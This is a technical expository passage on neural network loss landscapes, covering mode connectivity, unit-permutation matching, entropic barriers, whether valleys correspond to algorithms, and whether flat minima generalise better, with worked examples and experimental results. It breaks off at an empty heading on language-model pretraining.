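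In the same year, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues found low-loss paths with a method chemists use to trace how molecules rearrange (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, 2018). It starts with a row of points on the straight line between two networks. The points move downhill, but only at right angles to the path, while imaginary springs between neighbours keep them from sliding back to the ends. If the loss between two neighbours is still too high, the method inserts a new point there and continues. The existence of low-loss paths between trained networks became known as mode connectivity.

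Researchers found these paths by searching for them, and Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a search can find a plane on which the loss forms almost any picture. A single low-loss path is still enough to show that one exists, but it doesn't show what a typical path between two networks looks like. The high loss along the straight line between them suggests that most paths also pass through high loss.

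A low error rate along a path would have been much weaker evidence than a low loss. In an n-layer ReLU network without batch normalisation, multiplying the weights of every layer by a positive number t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ multiplies all the outputs by tⁿ. The largest output stays the largest, so the network's predictions don't change. A path can therefore shrink one network to the origin and grow the other from there, and accuracy never falls below that of the worse network except at the origin itself. Garipov and colleagues describe this path and call it trivial. The loss rises along it because a network whose outputs are all near zero gives every class about the same probability, which with ten classes means a loss of about 2.3.

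Their own paths also pass through networks that behave differently from those at the ends. They averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along the path. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the pair made as few errors as the two separately trained end networks did together. If every network on the path computed the same function with different weights, averaging would not have reduced the errors.

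### Straight paths and a shared beginning

Straight low-loss paths are rarer, and they need some special relation between the two networks, such as a shared start to training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues train a network for k steps, make two copies, and train each copy to the end with the data in a different random order. They then measure the barrier on the straight line between the two trained networks. If the barrier is about zero, the pair has linear mode connectivity, and they call the network stable to SGD noise from step k onwards.

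Standard image classifiers become stable early in training. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. The barrier between copies was high when they separated near the start of training, and it fell quickly the later they separated. So a network's region, as defined by the straight-line test, seems to be fixed early, and until then the order of the training examples can change it.

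Another obstacle to straight paths is that the units of a layer have no natural order. In the four-weight network, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are the same network with its two units swapped. Halfway between them, all four weights are ½, the output is ½ and the loss is ⅛. Swapping the units of one network back removes this barrier, because the two points then coincide. A layer of 512 units has about 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and each puts the same function at a different point in parameter space.

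*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a thesis on combining networks by averaging their weights, reviews the methods for undoing such reorderings. One method pairs units that respond alike to the same data. Another pairs units with similar weights and needs no data, but solving for all layers at once exactly would take too much computation, so in practice it works on one layer at a time. A third learns the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks, which works best but takes extra training. Even after good matching, averaging can distort the typical size of the signals inside the network, and restoring it lowers the barrier further.

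These methods rest on a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions that training finds would lie in one valley, with no barriers on the straight lines between them, if their units were put in the right order. If this is true, separately trained networks lie in separate valleys largely because the order of their units is arbitrary.

The evidence comes mostly from matching pairs of networks, and success with many separate pairs does not yet show that a whole collection fits into a single valley. If one reorders network A to match B, reorders the result to match C, and then matches that to the original A, the network should return to its starting point. When Crisostomi tried this with Git Re-Basin, a widely used matching method, the network ended up in a different low-loss region, at a distance of about 41 from where it started. Crisostomi proposes matching every network to one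 shared arrangement, which guarantees that such round trips are consistent. Because the matchings are only approximate, the failure may lie in the method rather than the conjecture.

### Wedges that cross

Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, suggest replacing the valleys with a picture in which the low-loss region consists of many flat pieces, which they call wedges. Each wedge extends very far in most directions and is thin in the remaining few. In their simplest model, the wedges line up with the axes of the parameter space, and the loss is the distance to the nearest wedge.

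In three dimensions, if the wedges are long in two directions, they are the three coordinate planes, and the loss at a point is the smallest absolute value among its coordinates. The points (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) both have zero loss, but they lie on different planes. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (1.5, 2, 1.5), the loss is 1.5. The loss stays at zero along the route through (0, 2, 0), a point where the two planes cross. This route has two straight pieces and one bend, like the chains of Garipov and colleagues.

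Fort and Jastrzebski designed the model to have connected solutions, so it can't explain why real solutions are connected. Its other consequences are better tests. A path that changes wedges should leave the straight line between its endpoints in one direction during its first half and in a different direction during its second. They found this in a small image classifier by dividing the straight line into segments and lowering the loss for each segment while moving only at right angles to the line. The displacements pointed the same way within each half of the resulting path, but those in the first half were nearly perpendicular to those in the second.

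The model also implies more steep directions where two wedges cross, because the crossing is thin in every direction in which either wedge is thin. In a classifier of clothing images, they counted about 300 steep directions at each end of a path and more in the middle. If all wedges cross, low-loss regions should also join many networks at once, not just pairs. They found such regions for up to about ten networks. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found volumes of low loss that join many separately trained networks.

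A common technique saves several copies of a network during one training run and averages their weights. Based on the model, Fort and Jastrzebski also expected this to work at a low learning rate, where the copies stay on one wedge, and to fail when the rate is high enough to move the network between wedges. In their test, the averaged network was worse than a single copy at high rates.

The wedges are still a drawing, and Fort and Jastrzebski present them as a summary of observations, not a derivation. But unlike a range of hills, this drawing depends on having many dimensions. Two planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line, while in a million-dimensional space, two flat pieces that are each thin in a thousand directions share at least 998,000 dimensions wherever they cross.

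### Generators and caption matchers

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from small image classifiers. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) extended it to nine families of classifier and to pairs of networks trained with different settings, using a method that moves one layer at a time. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (August 2026) adapted this method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which matches photographs to captions.

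The method starts at one trained network and moves a group of layers slightly towards the other network. It rescales the weights to their usual spread, trains the network until the loss is low again, and repeats, including more layers over time. For the diffusion model, this took 16,400 rounds and 59 hours on one graphics processor.

NanoCLIP's training loss stayed below 0.09 along the whole path. Between the same two networks, the chemistry method of Draxler and colleagues produced a path on which the loss reached 6.69 and accuracy fell to 5%. So when one search finds no low-loss path between two networks, a better search may still find one. Even the successful paths stopped short of their targets, with some layers ending about a tenth of the original distance away. For the diffusion model, a straight line covered the rest and raised the maximum loss only from 0.034 to 0.038.

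The networks in the middle of the diffusion path generated worse pictures than those at the ends, by a standard measure of image quality, although their training loss was about the same. The loss on test images rose as high as 0.15 and ended near 0.04. Garipov and colleagues' results include a milder case, a chain on which the training loss hardly changed but the test error rose from 4.5% to 10.4%. Networks along a path of low training loss are therefore not necessarily equally good.

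### Why training does not use the paths

In practice, a network trained with SGD settles near one solution and stays there, even if low-loss paths connect that solution to others and the noise in SGD might seem able to carry the network along them. Di Carlo and colleagues explain this with an effect that does not require any rise in the loss.

They first used the method of Draxler and colleagues to find paths between CIFAR-10 classifiers. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends. But the curvature rose sharply away from the ends, whether they measured it by the largest Hessian eigenvalue or by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The valley therefore narrows between the networks, which agrees with the extra steep directions that Fort and Jastrzebski counted in the middle of their paths.

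An example with two variables shows why narrowing walls matter. Let y be the position along the floor and x the position across it, with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²,

where g(y) is the steepness of the walls at y. On the floor, x is zero and so is the loss, whatever y is. Without noise, a network on the floor stays where it is. Now add random kicks of strength T, which Di Carlo and colleagues call the temperature and which in training is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The kicks keep pushing x up the walls and the slope pulls it back, so that on average

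⟨x²⟩ = T / g(y).

While x is away from zero, there is also a slope along y. The force in that direction is

−∂V/∂y = −½ g′(y) x².

If x jitters much faster than y moves, x² can be replaced by its average:

−½ g′(y) · T / g(y) = −d/dy [ (T/2) ln g(y) ].

So y moves as if the level floor had a height of (T/2) ln g(y), and it drifts towards the place where the walls are gentlest. Di Carlo and colleagues give the height as T ln g(y) because their derivation drops the factor ½ from V. Their formula is right for two steep directions with the same g. With k such directions, the height is (kT/2) ln g(y).

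They call the resulting obstacle an entropic barrier, a term from the physics of heat, where random motion favours states with more room. In the long run, the chance of finding the network near y is proportional to g(y)^(−k/2). If the walls are four times as steep in the middle of the path as at the ends, the network is half as likely to be in the middle when there is one steep direction, and about 10³⁰ times less likely when there are a hundred. This calculation assumes that all hundred directions steepen together. The measurements partly support that assumption, since all the estimated curvatures rose towards the middle of the path. But the noise of SGD is not equally strong in every direction, so the size of the factor is unreliable.

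To observe the drift, they placed networks on a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point of the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the nearer end, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise drives the motion. Near the end of the path, the networks even moved up a slight rise in the loss. This can happen in the example if the height of the floor, ℓ(y), varies along the valley. The network then drifts towards lower values of ℓ(y) + (kT/2) ln g(y), and with enough noise the second term outweighs the first.

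Without the repeated correction, the networks left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore shows a push along the path, but it doesn't show that an uncorrected network would return to either end. The search may also have missed flatter routes. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found the same rise in curvature on the straight lines between copies that had shared the start of their training. On those lines, the loss barrier faded once the copies had shared enough training, but the rise in curvature persisted even for copies that separated later.

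Two networks can be connected even though ordinary training would not get from one to the other. Yao and colleagues needed thousands of rounds of deliberate movement toward a destination they knew from the start. SGD has no such target, and noise pushes it away from the narrow stretches it would have to cross. In practice, a level but narrow passage can confine training much as a hill would. The picture of separate valleys is therefore nearly right about where training goes, although it wrongly places a hill between the solutions.

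### Does a valley correspond to an algorithm?

People often speak as if each valley held one way of solving the task, so that a network's valley determines how it works. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They examined many copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a new final layer and the order of the training data.

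The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their results differed on sentences designed to detect shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that compares only the words in the two sentences will predict that it does. Only some of the copies made this mistake.

Juneja and colleagues compared two copies by measuring the loss on ordinary sentences along the straight line between them and taking the highest barrier on any stretch of it. By this measure the copies formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each and high ones between them. Copies in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger one took account of grammar, but tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any statement that appears as a grammatical unit inside the first sentence. A copy's cluster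 predicted its performance on the trick sentences much better than its sharpness did (the next section discusses the link between sharpness and quality). They also found clusters in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

As training went on, copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of the smaller cluster became more firmly settled in it. Reordering units did not remove the barriers, because the units were already in the best order according to the matching method. This limits two earlier results, since a shared pretrained start did not guarantee a straight low-loss path between copies, and the order of the units did not explain the barriers.

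These lines are all straight, but Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied curved ones in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, whose position revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box and ignored the picture, while networks trained on the plain images had to use the picture. Both kinds had a low loss on images with the box.

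No straight low-loss path joined the two kinds of network, even after their units were matched, but a smooth curve with one trained point in the middle did. Somewhere along the curve the network switches from one method to the other, and the loss does not show where. If a valley is everything reachable without climbing, then networks that work in completely different ways can share one.

Lubana and colleagues also state this as a theorem for networks with enough weights. One reader of an online essay discussed below examined the proof and concluded that it needs a layer with two units for every training example, which would be 100,000 units for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The theorem is therefore of little use for networks of ordinary size, and the evidence for those comes from the experiments.

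They conjecture that two networks must work differently if there is a barrier on the straight line between them, even after allowing for reordering and similar symmetries. The results of Juneja and colleagues fit this. But networks that work differently need not have a barrier between them. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the squared error is a convex function of the weights, so there is never a barrier between two perfect solutions, even if they use different inputs.

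Lubana and colleagues used the conjecture to try to stop a network from relying on the box. The network had been trained on images of which 60% had the box, and they fine-tuned it on 2,500 plain ones. With ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, it reached 75.7% on plain images and seemed to have stopped relying on the box. But when they kept the box and replaced the picture behind it, the network still gave the answer that the box indicated 83.4% of the time. They then added two terms to the loss, one to encourage a barrier on the straight line back to the old network and the other to encourage similar internal signals with and without the box. The new network scored 74.1% on plain images and followed the box only 8.75% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Both terms were necessary, so a barrier alone does not ensure that the network uses the right method. A later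 section discusses what such hidden habits imply for the goals of AI systems.

### Two algorithms at once

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising to generalising. The standard example is a small network that learns addition modulo a number such as 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. The network soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones. Much later, often with little visible change in the training loss, it begins to get the new ones right.

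In *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, Samin (2023) argues that a network that memorises first and generalises later develops both algorithms together in one region, rather than wandering through a memorising valley until it finds a way into a generalising one. Neel Nanda and colleagues had taken such a network apart and found that the circuits for the general method begin to form almost at the start of training and grow steadily while memorisation still determines nearly all of the output. On this reading, the sudden jump to generalising only marks the point where the general algorithm has become accurate enough to take over.

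Samin suggests thinking of two bowls added together. Let a measure how far memorisation has come and b how far the general method has, with the loss

½(1 − a)² + 0.005(1 − b)².

Both start at zero. After 5 units of training time, a has reached 0.99 and the loss has fallen by 99%, while b is only at 0.05. By 300 units, b has reached 0.95, but the loss has hardly changed further. The surface is a single bowl and b grows from the first step, but training would seem to have finished early to anyone watching the loss. The example assumes that the two methods do not interfere with each other, so it leaves out how they compete for control of the output.

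One reader objected that Samin's point depends on what counts as a valley. If every point in a valley has to implement exactly the same algorithm, then each new piece of circuitry moves the network into another valley, and it passes through dozens during training. Valleys then correspond to algorithms by definition, but nobody can find them by looking at the loss. Samin's point is about the valleys that a plot of the loss can show, so the objection doesn't refute it.

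Later work on grokking also supports the idea of one large region. A network that has learned to add all pairs of numbers also has a low loss on the training pairs, so the generalising solutions lie within the region of low training loss that also contains the memorising ones. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses this fact. It also connects two separately trained networks, both of which had grokked, by a path on which the loss over all pairs stays below 0.0015, so every network on the path can add.

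These accounts agree more than their wording suggests. Juneja and colleagues define a valley by straight paths, and their valleys correspond to strategies. Lubana and colleagues also allow curved paths, which merge those valleys into larger regions containing several mechanisms. Samin adds that even a single point can contain two algorithms, one of which barely affects the loss.

The two results conflict over whether a network's final strategy can be predicted early in training. The text classifiers deep inside a cluster stayed there, so Juneja and colleagues hope that it can. In grokking, a network's early behaviour is a poor guide to its final algorithm. Both observations may be right for their own setting, since BERT had already learned a great deal before its fine-tuning, whereas the adding networks started from scratch and kept training long after they had fitted their examples. Samin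 also doubts how far the grokking result applies to large language models, because the adding networks have far more weights than their task needs and large language models do not. The evidence from the text classifiers covers more runs and more than one task, and is probably the better guide to ordinary fine-tuning. But it concerns networks whose strategy already shows in their answers, and a method that is still forming would not appear in a plot of barriers.

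## Does a flat minimum mean a better model?

Two networks can fit the same training examples equally well and still perform differently on new ones. A popular rule predicts that the network at the flatter minimum, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights change, will do better. Supporters have given three reasons for this rule, based on information, shifted curves and volume.

### The case for flatness

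In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a network in a wide, nearly level region of the loss takes less information to describe. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, moving it a distance x from its best value raises the loss by ½κx², and we can accept a rise of 0.005. If the curvature κ is 1, the weight can be off by 0.1 either way, so ten values cover the whole range, and picking one takes about 3.3 bits. If κ is 100, the weight can be off by only 0.01, so we need 100 values, and picking one takes about 6.6 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a network with a short description is less likely to fit its training examples by luck.

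*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known drawing of the idea. It shows the training loss as a curve with one wide valley and one narrow valley, and the loss on new examples as nearly the same curve, shifted slightly sideways. If the shift is 0.1, the loss on new examples is 0.005 at the bottom of a training-loss valley with curvature 1 and 0.5 at the bottom of one with curvature 100.

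Keskar and colleagues wanted to explain why networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data. They trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches that held a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they let every weight w change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), searched for the changes that raised the loss most, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

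| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
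| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch networks reached sharper minima and were less accurate in all six cases. Around these minima, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that large batches are not noisy enough to do so.

But the increase in sharpness is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. On the digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the shallow network's sharpness rose about ninefold and its accuracy fell by 3 points. Batch size also affects the number of updates, not just the noise. One pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 takes 196 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the accuracy gap to this shortage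 of updates and closed it by training for more updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, after changes to the learning rate. So large batches don't have to produce worse networks, and the original experiment can't show that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy.

### The volume argument

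The third reason for preferring flat minima relies on the number of dimensions. If one basin is 1% wider than another in each of a million dimensions, its volume is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³²¹, times as large. A random search would almost never land in the narrower one.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, tried to measure this. To get bad minima to compare with good ones, they "poisoned" the training of some networks by adding a second term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%.

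To estimate the volume of a basin, they moved away from the minimum in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss passed a fixed cutoff. In n dimensions the volume is

V = ωₙ · E[rⁿ],

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and E stands for the average over directions. The good basins came out at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large as the bad ones. That sounds like an enormous difference in shape, but it needn't be. If the network had 269,722 weights, as a similar one in their experiments did, a radius about 9% larger would be enough.

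The volume estimate is unreliable. A random direction shows the average curvature, as an earlier section explained, but a bowl's volume depends on the product of all its curvatures. If a bowl of the same dimension has curvature 1 in half its principal directions and 100 in the other half, nearly every random direction has a curvature close to 50.5, but a round bowl with the same volume would have a curvature of 10. The estimate from 3,000 directions would be too small by a factor of more than 10⁹⁴⁰⁰⁰, far more than the difference that Huang and colleagues reported. Such errors might partly cancel when we compare two basins, but this isn't guaranteed.

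Even with exact volumes, the argument would require training to pick a point in parameter space at random. Gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point, so its chance of reaching a minimum depends on how many starting points lead there. Suppose a line is ten units long. Nine units slope down to a pit 0.1 wide, and the last unit slopes down to a level floor 0.5 wide. A point picked at random is five times as likely to be on the floor as in the pit, but gradient descent from a random start ends in the pit nine times out of ten.

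The poisoned networks are a counterexample to the dart comparison. They started from the same weights as the ordinary networks and reached their tiny basins easily, because the added term changed the slope. On a small artificial dataset, Huang and colleagues also found bad minima close to every point they checked along SGD's path. SGD may have avoided these minima because their basins are small, as the volume argument holds, or because the slope of the ordinary loss doesn't lead to them. Huang and colleagues leave open how to identify the true basins of attraction. A later section discusses volume arguments about the goals of AI systems.

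### One function, any sharpness

Huang and colleagues also ask how to define "volume", since rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that this problem affects nearly every measure of flatness.

As explained earlier, multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. But the same change to a second-layer weight now acts on a signal ten times as large, so it moves the output ten times as far. Curvature grows with the square of this effect, so it rises 100-fold for the second layer's weights and falls 100-fold for the first layer's.

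In the two-weight network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂² wherever the loss is zero. It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function. Multiplying one weight and dividing the other by a large enough factor can make the sharpness as large as one likes. Dinh and colleagues prove this for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a ReLU network, and they show that in deeper networks the same rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once.

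The volume of the low-loss region is no better as a measure of flatness. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip gets thinner as w₁ grows, but its total area is infinite, because it has an area of 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, another 0.46 between 10 and 100, and the same for every further tenfold increase. Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected low-loss region around any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. By Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, which uses the size of this region, all such minima are equally flat.

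In the drawing with the shifted curve, the sharp valley does worse only because the drawing gives both valleys the same shift. Rescaling a weight changes the shift as well as the curvature. Suppose a valley has curvature 1 and the curve for new examples is shifted by 0.1, so the loss on new examples is 0.005. If we measure the same weight in units ten times as large, the curvature becomes 100 but the shift becomes 0.01, so the loss is still 0.005.

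Training may not produce such lopsided networks. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² constant in the two-weight network, so weights that start at similar sizes end at similar sizes. Among networks that people actually train, flatter minima could therefore still tend to give better models. Dinh and colleagues rule out only that raw flatness by itself explains why a network does well on new examples.

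### Repairing the measure

The standard repair, adaptive sharpness, lets each weight change in proportion to its own size. It is defined as the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight,

where ρ is a small fraction. If both weights of the two-weight network can change by 0.1, the loss can rise to 0.022 from (1, 1) and to 0.52 from (10, 0.1). If both can change by 10%, it can rise to 0.022 from either point. This is the idea behind the filter normalisation of Li and colleagues, applied to single weights. Other repaired measures include the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on how the loss responds when all the weights grow in proportion, and relative flatness, which multiplies curvatures by the sizes of the weights they belong to.

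A second kind of rescaling can also distort measurements of flatness. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident without changing any answer. If the network gives a small probability q to the wrong answer, its loss is about q. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is q(1 − q), which is also about q. Reducing the loss a hundredfold therefore makes the surface look about a hundred times flatter. Rescaling the outputs to a standard spread before measuring can prevent this.

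In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness with and without this correction. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and error across models, which is 1 if the sharper model of every pair has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower one.

The first experiment used 56 vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. All were trained on ImageNet, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With the correction, sharpness separated models trained with parts of the network randomly switched off from those trained without this, but neither group had consistently lower error. Without the correction, the flattest models tended to have the highest errors.

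Andriushchenko and colleagues next tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Nearly all had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict their errors on ordinary test images, but the sharper versions did better on sketches and other unusual pictures. The researchers attribute this advantage to the learning rate. Fine-tuning at a low rate leaves a sharper model but preserves more of what CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset.

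They also examined 50 copies of BERT that differed only in random seed. On some of the trick sentences that Juneja and colleagues used, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. No correlation between sharpness and error rate was higher than 0.04.

Some of these models had not fitted their training data closely, so their sharpness might have been measured too far from a minimum. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same alterations to the images, flatter ones had lower test errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with the output correction and −0.36 without it. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

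They also give a reason to doubt that any single measure will work everywhere. In a very simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and another equals the largest of them. A network with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with (½, ½, ½, ½) by the first measure (1 versus 2) but sharper by the second (1 versus ½). Which measure predicts better depends on whether the true pattern involves a few inputs or many, and the shape of the loss doesn't show which is the case.

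### Sharper and better

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the preference for flatness into training. Before each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the slope there and then applies that slope to the original weights:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

SAM often improves accuracy, which many researchers have taken as evidence that flatness helps. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) checked whether SAM really produces flatter networks. They trained image classifiers in six ways, with ten random seeds for each. For a given seed, all six networks started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10.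 "Augmentation" means randomly rotating and cropping the training images. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean a sharper network, despite the name of the final column.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
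| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The plain network had the flattest minimum and the lowest accuracy. Its confidence was also the worst calibrated, and it performed worse on blurred or noisy images than the networks trained with SAM or augmentation.

I would not read too much into the largest differences in this table.

The plain network's training loss was 0.0001, while the augmented one still got about 1% of its training images wrong. Each mistake has a loss of at least 0.69, so the augmented network's average loss was at least 0.007, about 70 times higher. A lower loss makes a classifier look flatter, and neither measure in the table includes the output correction. The difference in loss alone might therefore account for much of the 84-fold difference in relative flatness. The comparison between SAM and plain training is harder to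 dismiss, because both networks got nearly all their training images right.

The pattern also has exceptions. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and made the network slightly flatter. On CIFAR-10, raising SAM's distance ρ to 0.5 produced a very sharp network that scored only 62.9%. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no level of sharpness is best for every task.

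One experiment suggests that sharpness reflects how tightly the task constrains the network. Small networks learned to separate two rings of points. As the rings moved closer together, the networks became sharper, but all of them still classified every new point correctly. The boundary between the rings had less room to move, so smaller changes to the weights could cause mistakes.

Memorising can make a network sharper too, but how much depends on the measure. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, while relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47. By relative flatness, the network that had memorised random labels was about a hundred times flatter than the most accurate network in the table. They took these measurements with the original labels, which that network had never learned, so its numbers don't describe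 a minimum of the loss it was trained on.

### Where flatness still predicts quality

Flatness has predicted generalisation better when the networks compared differ in little else. It predicted the accuracy of ResNets trained with the same image alterations, and among the networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained without regularisation, the flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. An influential comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020 found a strong link between flatness and generalisation across many small image classifiers, but critics replied that averaging over so many settings can hide cases where a measure fails.

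Mason-Williams and colleagues also list recent studies that favour flatness. Some link it to accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and the robustness of agents trained by reward. The most persuasive is a 2025 study of grokking by Han and colleagues, because they changed flatness directly. When they kept relative flatness from improving during training, the network had trouble moving from memorising to generalising. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though intervening on the weights can interfere with learning in other ways.

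So flatness can help developers choose between two runs of the same recipe, but it is a poor way to choose between different recipes. Developers more often need to choose between recipes, and the slogan "flat minima generalise better" wrongly suggests that flatness can help them do it.

### The step size helps to set the sharpness

These results are mixed partly because the optimiser helps determine how sharp a network can become. On the curve ½Sx², each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size and S is the curvature, so x grows in magnitude if S exceeds 2/η. With a step size of 0.02, that limit is 100. At a curvature of 90, the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks. At a curvature of 110, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps x is about six times as large.

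The sharpness usually rises during training, for reasons nobody has fully explained, until it reaches the limit of 2/η. Training then continues around this limit without blowing up, a regime called the edge of stability, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. In one of their examples, a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01 reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the loss went up. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This kept happening for the rest of training, while the loss fell in the long run.

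The swings themselves bring the sharpness down. Suppose the loss is

½yx² − 0.1y,

so that y is the curvature along x. The second term pushes y upwards at a steady rate of 0.1. The first pushes it downwards at a rate of ½x², which is negligible while x is small. With η = 0.02, y rises past 100, the swings in x grow, and the downward push grows with them until y falls again. The two pushes balance when x² is 0.2 and y is 100. The previous section described the same effect with random noise in place of the swings.

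For a real network, Cohen and colleagues average over the swings. If x is the displacement along the steepest direction and S(w) is the sharpness, the average path goes downhill on

L(w) + ½⟨x²⟩S(w),

where ⟨x²⟩ adjusts itself to hold the sharpness at 2/η. They call this smooth path the central flow. Its derivation is informal, but it predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network closely. It covers only training that uses all the examples at every step.

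A network trained at the edge of stability has a sharpness of about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. That is about 100 for η = 0.02 and 200 for η = 0.01, regardless of which network does better on new examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also tends to fall as the learning rate rises. High rates often help when a network trains from scratch, so flatness appears beneficial there, but they can harm a fine-tuned model such as CLIP, which makes flatness appear harmful.

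The limit is different for Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it as

(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is the weight that Adam gives to past slopes. For β₁ = 0.9 this is 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. It applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight's step, so the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the rescaled one stays at the limit.

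### Flatness in language-model pretraining

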